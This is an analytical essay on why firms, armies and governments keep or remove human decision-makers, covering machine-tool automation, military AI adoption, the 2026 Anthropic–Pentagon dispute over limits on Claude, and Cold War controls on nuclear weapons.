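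Predictability can be worth paying for even when it doesn't reduce the average number of mistakes. If a company's clerks pay 100,000 invoices a year and get 1 percent of them wrong, with each mistake independent of the others, the company can expect about 1,000 mistakes a year, almost always between 900 and 1,100, and can budget for them. Software that made no mistakes for nine years and 10,000 in the tenth, after a large supplier changed the layout of its invoices, would have the same average, but a finance director would have good reason to prefer the clerks. In a paper summarized by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues propose that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind accuracy.

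A firm can also get predictability by choosing simpler software. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier reviewed about fifty cases where software predicted people's behavior in order to make decisions about them, in areas such as insurance and criminal justice. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old and easy to interpret. They say a major reason is safety, since complex models are harder to test for every situation.

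Companies introduced many of their controls because they distrusted people. A spending limit protects the firm from a careless or dishonest supervisor, and software might stay within the limit more consistently than the supervisor does. The limit gives a company a reason to keep the director who approves $100,000 purchases, but no particular reason to keep the clerk who enters the invoices.

### Managers, machinists and numerical control

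The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that American manufacturers did not choose the technology that cost least when they automated their machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal into parts. If he was right, these firms cared about more than savings.

In the 1940s a skilled machinist read the blueprint and guided the cutting. Engineers tried several ways of automating this work. With record-playback, which General Electric invented in 1946 and 1947, the machine recorded a machinist's movements as he made the first part and then repeated them, so each new part still required a machinist. With numerical control, a programmer described the part mathematically and a system converted the description into cutting commands. This moved the important decisions, at least in principle, from the shop floor to an office.

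According to Noble, managers rejected promising alternatives because these left skilled workers in control of production. General Electric had gone through the largest strike in its history in 1946, and its managers saw the machinist's role in record-playback as a defect. Numerical control did not prevail by being cheaper, and the Air Force created a market for it when cost-minded manufacturers had not. Noble's earlier essay *Social Choice in Machine Design* described machines that performed poorly and cost too much for small firms, although the military had spent $62 million on development alone.

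In the mid-1960s the Air Force also made a promotional film, *Modern Manufacturing: A Command Performance*, which offered the heads of metalworking firms something close to a general's idea of a well-run army. A blog post, *Your Tax Dollars at Work* (2013), quotes Noble's description of the opening scene, in which a manager at an oak desk sketches a part and barks "Orders to the plant!" into a microphone, and his words are automatically turned into computer commands.

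Noble's critics explained the use of numerical control in economic terms. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in December 1984, B. Kuttner, president of a Michigan company called Computer Tool and Die Systems, wrote that it was the practical way to make between 50 and 2,000 copies of a part. Larger batches justified a special machine, and skilled handwork was still economical for smaller ones. He estimated that about 90 percent of the machines were in job shops, small firms that make parts to order, over half of which had fewer than ten employees. A firm that small hardly needs an elaborate system for controlling its workers. Kuttner had never seen a shop switch to numerical control successfully without an experienced machinist in control. He granted that aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting, but thought they were not typical.

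James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, agreed that numerical control could make a shop more flexible but disputed Kuttner's figures. A 1983 industry inventory found 60 percent of numerically controlled equipment in plants with more than a hundred employees. Those plants also had 60 percent of all machine tools, so by then numerical control was no more common among the tools in large plants than in small ones. This counts against Noble's argument as well as Kuttner's, although it is weak evidence about the 1950s, when the machines were so expensive that companies bought them only with Air Force subsidies.

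The Air Force also had an engineering reason to prefer numerical control. It wanted large, intricate aircraft parts cut accurately, because these would be stronger for their weight, and record-playback could only repeat what a machinist could do. The reference publisher EBSCO credits numerical control's success to both its technical merits and the greater control it gave managers.

In this history, managers' desire for control is hard to separate from their desire to save money. A manager who has just been through a strike may want to depend less on machinists because strikes are expensive. Since the Air Force was paying, firms also gave up little profit to get the control they wanted. Their choice is some evidence that managers valued control, but poor evidence of how much they would have paid for it.

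Even so, the history makes it harder to believe that firms want only to cut costs. But a manager's desire for control does little to protect the machinist, because a skilled employee who decides how to cut the metal holds some of the control that managers want for themselves. Goldfarb and Lindsay made the same point about military commanders, arguing that decisions move to the top when machines carry out orders exactly as given. A chief executive who dislikes surprises might prefer AI agents that apply head-office policy uniformly to five hundred branch managers who each interpret it. People would still be in charge of the company, but there would be far fewer of them, and they would be further from the customers.

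Record-playback has a modern counterpart. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) describes a rush to record how professionals work in order to train AI models, and gives Meta's study of its own employees as an example. General Electric still needed the machinist because each new part required another recording, whereas the new recordings are often used to train models that will handle new tasks without the employee. Unger and Narayanan would rather use them to build agents that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, so that people can intervene. They say that the industry prefers full automation partly because of economic incentives, and that only a small but growing number of businesses have turned to collaboration after disappointing results with automation. This account of the market is more guarded than the one Narayanan gave in 2025.

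### Losses that fall on other people

A firm guards against theft, bad contracts and lost customers because it pays for them. It has much less reason to employ a reviewer who mainly protects strangers, which is why the claims office in the earlier example dropped its reviewer. This is the most serious objection to the first reply, and Narayanan and Kapoor supply much of the evidence for it. They say races to cut safety have been extremely common, and list American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early aviation as examples. In each industry, companies could leave the harm from poor safety to fall on workers or customers, who found it hard to judge the danger.

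A firm's share of the loss depends partly on whether anyone can trace the harm to it. A car crash can be traced to a time, a place and a manufacturer. Researchers still disagree about how social media's recommendation algorithms affect people, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that market forces arguably failed there while regulators were slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. If an AI agent sends $50,000 to the wrong account, the error is easy to trace, as with a car crash. Slightly unfair screening of thousands of job applicants is more like social media, since a rejected applicant has no way of knowing that the software was at fault.

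Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments can change the share of the loss that firms bear. Inspectors can check how a company works, courts can make it pay for the harm it causes, and labeling rules can make it tell customers what they are buying. Once companies bear the costs of their own safety practices, they argue, companies will stop racing to cut safety. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and the *AI 2027* researchers also agreed that AI should not control critical systems autonomously, so they don't rely on the market alone for the most dangerous uses.

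Such changes can take a long time. In the early decades of the automobile, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. About a century later, Cruise lost its license after an accident.

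## The case that armies face stronger pressure than firms to remove people

Regulators could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road after its accident, but no outside authority can ground an army's drones in the middle of a war. An army that holds back while its enemy doesn't may lose. The second reply to the objection is that a restraint armies kept under such pressure should be easier for firms to keep, because firms usually risk only money.

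### Rivalry, costs and secrecy

Scott Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, argues that rivalry, burdens that fall on others, and secrecy all push armed forces to adopt AI faster than firms do. He makes this case in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026), an essay for the website Lawfare whose title is a response to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*.

An army that waits a year to adopt AI may face an enemy that already uses it, and even a small gain in speed or precision can matter in battle. Since nobody knows how much AI will help, planners prepare for the worst case. Procurement rules also make it easier for the military to move fast, because it can buy in secret or speed up a purchase by declaring an urgent need. A hospital, in contrast, loses little by waiting a year to buy a diagnostic tool, and its doctors avoid the lawsuits that might follow if they relied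 on software outside standard practice.

Sullivan also argues that the military bears less of the loss from its mistakes. A company that rushes out a bad hiring tool can lose lawsuits, customers and money it needed for something else. When a weapons program fails, taxpayers bear the loss. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic separate contracts worth up to $200 million each, and could afford for some of them to fail.

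Civilians in the war zone suffer the most harm, even when the software makes no mistakes. Sullivan writes that the Israeli military went from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day with AI tools called Lavender and Habsora. The law of war requires an army to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military value of each strike separately. If it permits a strike on a certain kind of target even though two bystanders will probably die, an army that finds ten such targets may lawfully kill 20 bystanders, and one that finds a thousand may lawfully kill 2,000, without anyone having to justify the total.

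Outsiders also have more trouble catching the military's errors. If a chatbot invents a legal citation, the judge notices. But armies classify the data needed to check a strike independently, governments can invoke state secrets to keep evidence out of court, and judges defer to officials on national security. Commanders often don't know the truth either. Sullivan cites military researchers who traced about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification.

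In the inequality given earlier, rivalry raises d, the cost of delay, while the other two conditions lower s, the share of the loss that the organization bears. Rivalry probably matters more. Even if the invented air force bore only a tenth of the loss from a bad strike, review would still save it $5,000 a strike and cost $500. It would drop the reviewer only if waiting for him cost more than $4,500 a strike. That is easy to imagine when the target is an incoming missile but unlikely when it is a parked truck.

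Most of Sullivan's evidence concerns how fast armies adopt AI, and an army can adopt AI quickly while a person still approves each strike. The two are connected, since an officer who had to review 100 targets in a ten-hour shift would have six minutes for each. But the Gaza figures don't show whether anyone removed people from the decision. Sullivan also judges firms less harshly than Narayanan and Kapoor, who listed several industries in which companies left workers or customers to bear the harm, so this problem isn't limited to armies.

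### Orders to move faster

In January the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy built around speed. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law, and he told officials to review the funding of military exercises that made no meaningful use of AI. One of his seven flagship projects would develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it.

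Sullivan sees no private-sector equivalent of this mandate, because most firms decide for themselves when to adopt AI. That is true across the economy, but a chief executive can give much the same order within one company. Hegseth also did not tell anyone to take people out of decisions to kill. The strategy is strong evidence that the Pentagon's leaders feel they are in a race, but weaker evidence of what they would give up to win it.

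### War at machine speed

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast 80,000 Hours how a race to automate could remove people from decisions even if no general wanted it to. In his scenario, attackers use swarms of thousands of drones that coordinate with one another. Defenders can't respond to a swarm by hand, so they automate, and the attackers then automate more of the attack. Eventually the people on each side are like coaches on the sidelines, who can change the general instructions but can't intervene in a play.

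Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if a rival's machines made faster but worse decisions. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre treats this as a security dilemma. Each country automates to protect itself, which makes its rivals less safe, so they automate too. All may end up worse off. He doesn't call it an arms race, partly because, by one estimate, AI research accounted for only about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget in fiscal year 2020.

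He worries most about a "flash war". Trading algorithms have sometimes contributed to flash crashes, or sudden collapses in prices, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too quickly. Two automated armies might escalate a fight in the same way, but no regulator could halt it, and leaders who wanted to stop might find their forces acting faster than they could give orders.

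Trading firms also face this kind of pressure. They compete in milliseconds, and they took people out of decisions made at that speed, even though no enemy was threatening to destroy them.

In peacetime, armies may even be under less pressure than firms to remove people. Scharre says militaries tend to be conservative partly because nobody knows what will work until there is a war. A firm can see the expense of unnecessary reviewers in its accounts every quarter, but an army might keep unnecessary officers in its decisions for thirty years without finding out that they slow it down. Scharre reports a strong belief among senior American officers that people should stay in the loop, which he attributes to healthy skepticism about machines that sometimes get things wrong. He also recalls that the cavalry was unenthusiastic about tanks. If some officers resist automation for the same reasons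 as the cavalry, one lost battle could change their minds.

The wish to win also gives armies a reason for caution. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre argues that militaries will need rules for AI because they want weapons that work as intended, whatever they think about the ethics of autonomy. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. People were in the loop both times, but because of the automation they didn't properly understand what the system was doing. After the second incident, the military effectively took the Patriot out of action for the rest of the invasion, and so lost the benefit of its speed.

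Armies don't always follow this reasoning. Scharre's 2021 article describes the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The Pentagon continued with the Osprey because it wanted the aircraft's capabilities.

Pressure on armies supports the second reply only where armies resisted it, but Sullivan describes armed forces whose restraints are failing. Firms can also remove people without that kind of pressure. The claims office in the earlier example faced no enemy or deadline, yet it dropped its reviewer to save money.

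### "All lawful uses"

In a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted limits on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused to accept them. This reversed the roles that the objection gives to firms and armies.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

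In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Hegseth's strategy then made similar wording standard for the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the winter exchanging draft language with Emil Michael, an under secretary of war.

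Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account neither side disputes, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said he had many other vendors who had never raised them, and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would have meant treating the same company as essential to national security.

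Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Less than a day after that, Sullivan notes, the US military reportedly used Claude as it began its operations in Iran.

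Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. The terms apparently included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that soon leaked. He apologized for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), where he also noted that OpenAI itself had described its announcement as confusing. The memo is poor evidence of what OpenAI conceded or obtained, because a competitor wrote it in anger.

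### What each side wanted

Trump and Hegseth argued that the president and his appointees should decide how the military fights, unconstrained by a software company's terms of service. Their posts were insulting, but the argument was serious, because voters can replace a president but not Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thought that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful uses.

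Michael gave examples of that uncertainty. He said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the exclusions. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a fight.

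Anthropic answered with evidence that it couldn't reach, change or shut down a model already running on military systems, and the government did not rebut it. Amodei had also assured the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version.

On weapons, Anthropic's argument was mainly about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote in January that his proposals came from knowing how these models behave and fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do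 with information about Americans, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect them.

Amodei described the two exclusions as limits on broad areas of use that left operational decisions to the military, but the two are harder to separate than he suggested. If a commander wants Claude to choose targets in a battle, a contract that forbids it has settled an operational question in advance. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, a company executive would have had to settle that question by phone, on the spot.

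### Two lawsuits with opposite results

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **First ruling (2026)** | March 26: the judge blocks the designation while the case continues | April 8: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
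| **Main ruling (2026)** | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, by 2–1 |

Broadband Breakfast reported that after the March injunction, the administration removed the labels and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude. Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the Washington court that the administration had also appealed.

In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it and denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also found the designation unlawful under Section 3252, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, and its conduct didn't match the memo. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to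 choose its AI vendor, so her judgment protects a company's right to argue for limits on military AI but doesn't oblige the military to accept them. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government would probably appeal.

The Washington court had been more deferential from the start. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Sullivan says this kind of deference weakens outside checks on armies, though Lin's ruling shows that American courts don't always give it.

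The September ruling relied on a broader legal definition of supply-chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the definition requires no bad motive. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion and objected to applying it to a contractor that openly enforced its terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

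Both sides cited Claude's unpredictability. Amodei thought Claude too unreliable to trust with killing, while Katsas worried at a hearing in May that it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined Katsas's ruling, called Claude a black box. This uncertainty led Anthropic to ask for limits on Claude and gave the judges a reason to let the Pentagon exclude the company.

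Anthropic asked the full Washington court on October 13 to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company objects in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands and the one under Section 3252 does not.

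### Control over the machine and over its maker

On June 5, while both cases were pending, Trump sided with the Pentagon by signing a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11. Under it, vendors need approval to disable AI models that the military has deployed, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring warned its clients that agency heads must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy.

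The memorandum also orders faster adoption and revokes some of President Biden's restrictions, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains. Yet it requires AI systems to preserve accountability under the chain of command and to be "robust, steerable, controllable", in the words of the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the memorandum acknowledges the need for oversight of autonomous weapons.

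These demands are consistent if what matters is control by the chain of command. A president who wants machines to carry out his officers' orders has a reason to reject erratic software and to stop its maker from interfering, but he doesn't need a person to approve every shot. The episode therefore does little to weaken the first half of the objection, that commanders want control, but that wish alone is no reason to keep a person in the loop.

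The dispute is also weak evidence that the Pentagon wanted to remove people. Hegseth demanded the freedom to use Claude in any lawful way, but that doesn't mean he planned to let it kill without supervision. The department could have adopted Anthropic's technical judgment as its own policy and still refused to put it into a contract. The demand also came from political appointees, who may not share the habits of career officers. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though opposing the designation doesn't mean they wanted limits on autonomous weapons.

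Anthropic's motives are also hard to read. According to its evidence in court, it risked losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the government's measures took effect. It also said that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose, which suggests that its objection was not only about reliability. But an objection based on what "today's technology" can do weakens as the technology improves. Government lawyers also pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began, so investors may have valued its reputation for restraint, although Lin attributed the company's condition to the injunction.

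A fully autonomous weapon would replace people on the military's payroll, not Anthropic's, so Anthropic was not in the position the objection describes. Anthropic also sells Claude to businesses as an agent that can work without continual direction. Its refusal to allow one dangerous use of Claude doesn't show that its customers would keep paying a reviewer they could do without.

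## Who wanted human control of nuclear weapons

Documents from the early Cold War give little sign that officers kept people in charge of nuclear weapons because they valued human control. The documents mostly show officers asking for the bombs themselves. American generals wanted nuclear weapons close at hand and free of devices that might stop them from working. Civilians pushed for the best-known restraint, a lock that opens only with a code.

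### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the basic difficulty the always/never problem. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Feaver (2017) explained that the weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use, even after a surprise attack, because an enemy that thinks it can disable them has a reason to strike first. They must also never work without such an order, whether because of an accident, a thief or a rogue officer.

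Measures to prevent unauthorized launches can conflict with measures to ensure retaliation. A missile crew that needs a code from Washington can't start a war by itself, but it also can't retaliate if an attack destroys Washington before anyone sends the code. Giving the crew the code in advance would let it retaliate, but it would also let a rogue crew launch without authorization.

Some devices mostly avoid this conflict. Sensors in American warheads prevent an explosion unless the warhead goes through the forces and changes of altitude of a real attack, so merely dropping a bomb should not set it off. Even so, accidents came close to causing an explosion. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber lost a wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina. As one of its bombs fell, lanyards tripped safety devices, which moved into the armed position, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation,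 February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*.

Feaver also distinguishes assertive from delegative control. Under assertive control, leaders at the top keep the ability to use the weapons, for example by holding the codes. Under delegative control, they give commanders that ability and trust them to follow orders. War on the Rocks describes nuclear states as moving back and forth between the two. The political scientist Vipin Narang objects to such a simple division. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3* summarizes his view that every state delegates at some point in a crisis, so states differ mainly in how late they do it.

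A president who takes the codes away from a general makes control more assertive but no more human, because a person decides under either arrangement.

### The services asked for custody

In July 1945, three days before the first atomic test, an Army general signed a receipt for the plutonium. The armed services didn't get full custody of the weapons at their own storage sites until 1959, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978).

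Military officers and civilians long argued over who should control nuclear weapons. In 1946 Congress rejected a bill that would have let serving officers help run the atomic program, and gave the bombs to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. Some supporters hoped civilian control would attract scientists. Others feared that the armed forces, with their authoritarian training, would not respond to the public will.

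The services asked for the bombs back. In November 1947 General Brereton, who chaired the military's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that the services needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready to use them. In May 1948 General Kenneth Nichols argued that the weapons had to be within reach in an emergency and under a single military command. He also said that men couldn't rely on a bomb in battle if they had never handled or repaired one. Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. President Truman left them with the commission that summer, and the military acquired custody in stages during the 1950s.

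These officers plainly wanted control, as the objection to the precedent holds, but specifically they wanted to be able to use the bomb without first collecting it from a civilian. Nobody in the dispute proposed letting a machine decide anything, so the dispute doesn't show whether the officers would have preferred a person to a machine.

### A congressional tour and a physicist's idea

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied units across Europe, but American law required it to keep possession of them. For weapons that did not have to fire quickly, such as the Honest John rocket, an American custodian kept an essential part, like the arming plug, until an authenticated order arrived. The Jupiter missile had to fire too quickly for this, so American control of it depended on an agreement with the host government and on an American who had to take part in the launch.

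Congress had its own watchdog, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives. In November and December 1960, some of its members, led by Representative Chet Holifield, inspected bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist. The National Interest's *When to Shoot a Nuclear Bomb With Your Gun* recounts that at one airbase Agnew saw American bombs hanging under West German aircraft with what he later called a "token custodial arrangement". According to Gizmodo, he advised an American guard to shoot at the bombs if the guard ever worried that someone was about to misuse them.

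Agnew's better idea was an electronic lock with the master control in American hands. Holifield later told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that the group had worried about unstable governments, Communist infiltration and something like a "Colonel's Revolt", in which foreign officers might seize the weapons. At one base, the Americans depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach their supreme commander in Paris.

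According to the Department of Defense's history, the group's report recommended locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. The committee did not trust foreign officers with them. The report also accused the State and Defense Departments of evading the law by making secret arrangements with allies and not telling Congress, and the committee did not trust the Pentagon to be open about who had the weapons.

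The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, resisted putting locks on nuclear weapons. They argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were safe enough for their purpose. Engineers first called the lock a "prescribed action link" but renamed it a "permissive action link", which sounded less like a restriction on officers. In 1961, State Department analysts were more enthusiastic about the idea of an electronic lock that someone, possibly the president himself, could open from far away.

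### Wiesner's options and Kennedy's order

On May 29, 1962, President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him a memorandum on what the locks could do and how fast the government could install them. The memorandum and Kennedy's order are in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962).

Wiesner listed four objectives, from easiest to hardest:

- stopping a single psychotic individual;
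- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing American or allied forces from using the weapons without authority during a crisis or a battle;
- making the weapons useless to a group or foreign power that seized them by force.

Existing safeguards met the first objective, at least in part. The last would require weapons that destroyed themselves if anyone tried to bypass the lock, and engineers had not yet developed such weapons. Wiesner considered how much the best available equipment would help, rather than choosing among the objectives, and gave Kennedy five options.

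| Option | Weapons with locks | Total cost | Installation complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| 2 | All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
| 3 | All weapons for allied forces | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
| 4 | Option 3 plus weapons for American forces committed to NATO, except those based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
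| 5 | Option 4 plus American weapons based in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

Longer-range missiles and most bombs would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs couldn't easily take this lock, so technicians would cover the socket for the arming plug with a combination lock. The plugs for these bombs and for short-range weapons would go into safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no solution for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for troops to use near the front.

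Any level of command could hold the numbers that opened the lock. The president could keep them at a distant headquarters or release them to the American custodian beside the weapon, who would then be as ready to fire as he had been without the lock. The lock therefore made assertive control possible, but whether control was assertive depended on who held the numbers.

On June 6 Kennedy chose the fifth and largest option. He may have distrusted his own officers as well as foreign ones, since Wiesner's third objective explicitly covered American forces. He may also have chosen it for diplomatic reasons. Holifield complained that officials in the White House, State and Defense wanted uniform treatment within NATO. When they decided against giving allied alert aircraft a certain type of weapon, they also took it away from American alert units. Locks on everyone's weapons would have been easier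 to explain to the West Germans than locks on West German aircraft alone.

### "Disarmed in effect"

In September 1962 General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified to the Joint Committee before leaving to command NATO's forces in Europe. He accepted that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon, but he was much less willing to put them on weapons strictly in American custody. He warned that if a device were rushed through, "We can be disarmed in effect". Communications would be poor in a nuclear war, he argued, and American troops might find their weapons useless because an explosion had destroyed the headquarters that held the code.

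Holifield agreed with him. He said that Kennedy's order went further than the committee had anticipated, and that locking weapons that were aboard American ships and entirely under American control might cause needless obstruction or delay. The committee had written to the president to say so, and it wanted to see how the locks worked in the field before the government put them on everything. This is hard to reconcile with its 1960 recommendation for all weapons in NATO Europe, unless it had always meant only the weapons that allies could reach. Either way, the legislators who started the program did not distrust American officers enough to want their weapons locked.

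Wiesner's memorandum had anticipated Lemnitzer's complaint. Wiesner reasoned that any system of control needed a way to send an order to fire, and that the number that unlocked the weapons could be sent the same way. In a crisis, the president could also release the number early. But early release would help only if the president acted before communications failed, and Lemnitzer was worried about an attack that came too quickly for that.

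The locks spread slowly. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) put off a decision about the Air Force's Minuteman missiles until a feasibility study was ready. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that the Air Force's Strategic Air Command eventually got coded locks for Minuteman but set all the codes to eight zeros so that crews would always have them. By his account, confirming the zeros was on the crews' launch checklist until 1977. The Air Force told a congressional committee that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, which could be true even if Blair is right, because no Minuteman has ever been fired in war.

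If Blair is right, the zeros illustrate what Feaver calls the "paradox of control". The more tightly leaders restrict subordinates, even at the risk of keeping them from doing their jobs, the more reason subordinates have to get around the restrictions. The leaders may then think they still have control when they don't.

In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that many short-range nuclear weapons still had no permissive action links, twelve years after Kennedy's order. The Navy was the last service to finish installing them, in the late 1990s. It had a practical reason to resist, because a submarine in deep water is hard to reach by radio and a crew that depends on an outside code might never receive it.

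### Authority given in advance

Presidents didn't always want to keep the decision for themselves. Under pre-delegation, a president authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. President Eisenhower gave such an authorization in May 1957 for emergencies in which there was no time to get a decision from the president or anyone acting for him. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, by Feaver and Geers, takes its title from instructions based on that authorization.

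Eisenhower agreed reluctantly. He wrote parts of the instructions himself and told his defense secretary to brief the commanders so they would all understand the instructions the same way. In June 1958, discussing the use of nuclear air-defense weapons, he recalled Clausewitz's idea that war is a political act and said civil authorities would be expected to seek control.

Pre-delegation nevertheless spread well beyond air defense. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior commanders had authority to launch nuclear weapons. A plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of them, and responding to a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. In 1976 the government reportedly planned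 to revoke some or all of the earlier provisions, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that presidents up to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Whether any such authority exists now is secret.

Feaver and Geers write that pre-delegation appealed mainly because an enemy could no longer disarm the country by killing the president or cutting his communications. It was also nearly free, whereas communications that could survive every kind of attack would have been ruinously expensive. The danger was that a commander with this authority could make an unauthorized order look valid to everyone below him, because he had to have everything needed to give a valid one, including any codes.

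General Curtis LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command, had argued since 1950 that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington. In 1957 he went further, telling a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. That meant striking first while the president was still deciding, rather than retaliating after the president had been killed.

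Some officers were uncomfortable with so much discretion. General Horace Wade, who served under LeMay's successor, Thomas Power, later said he had worried that Power could launch the force himself under certain conditions.

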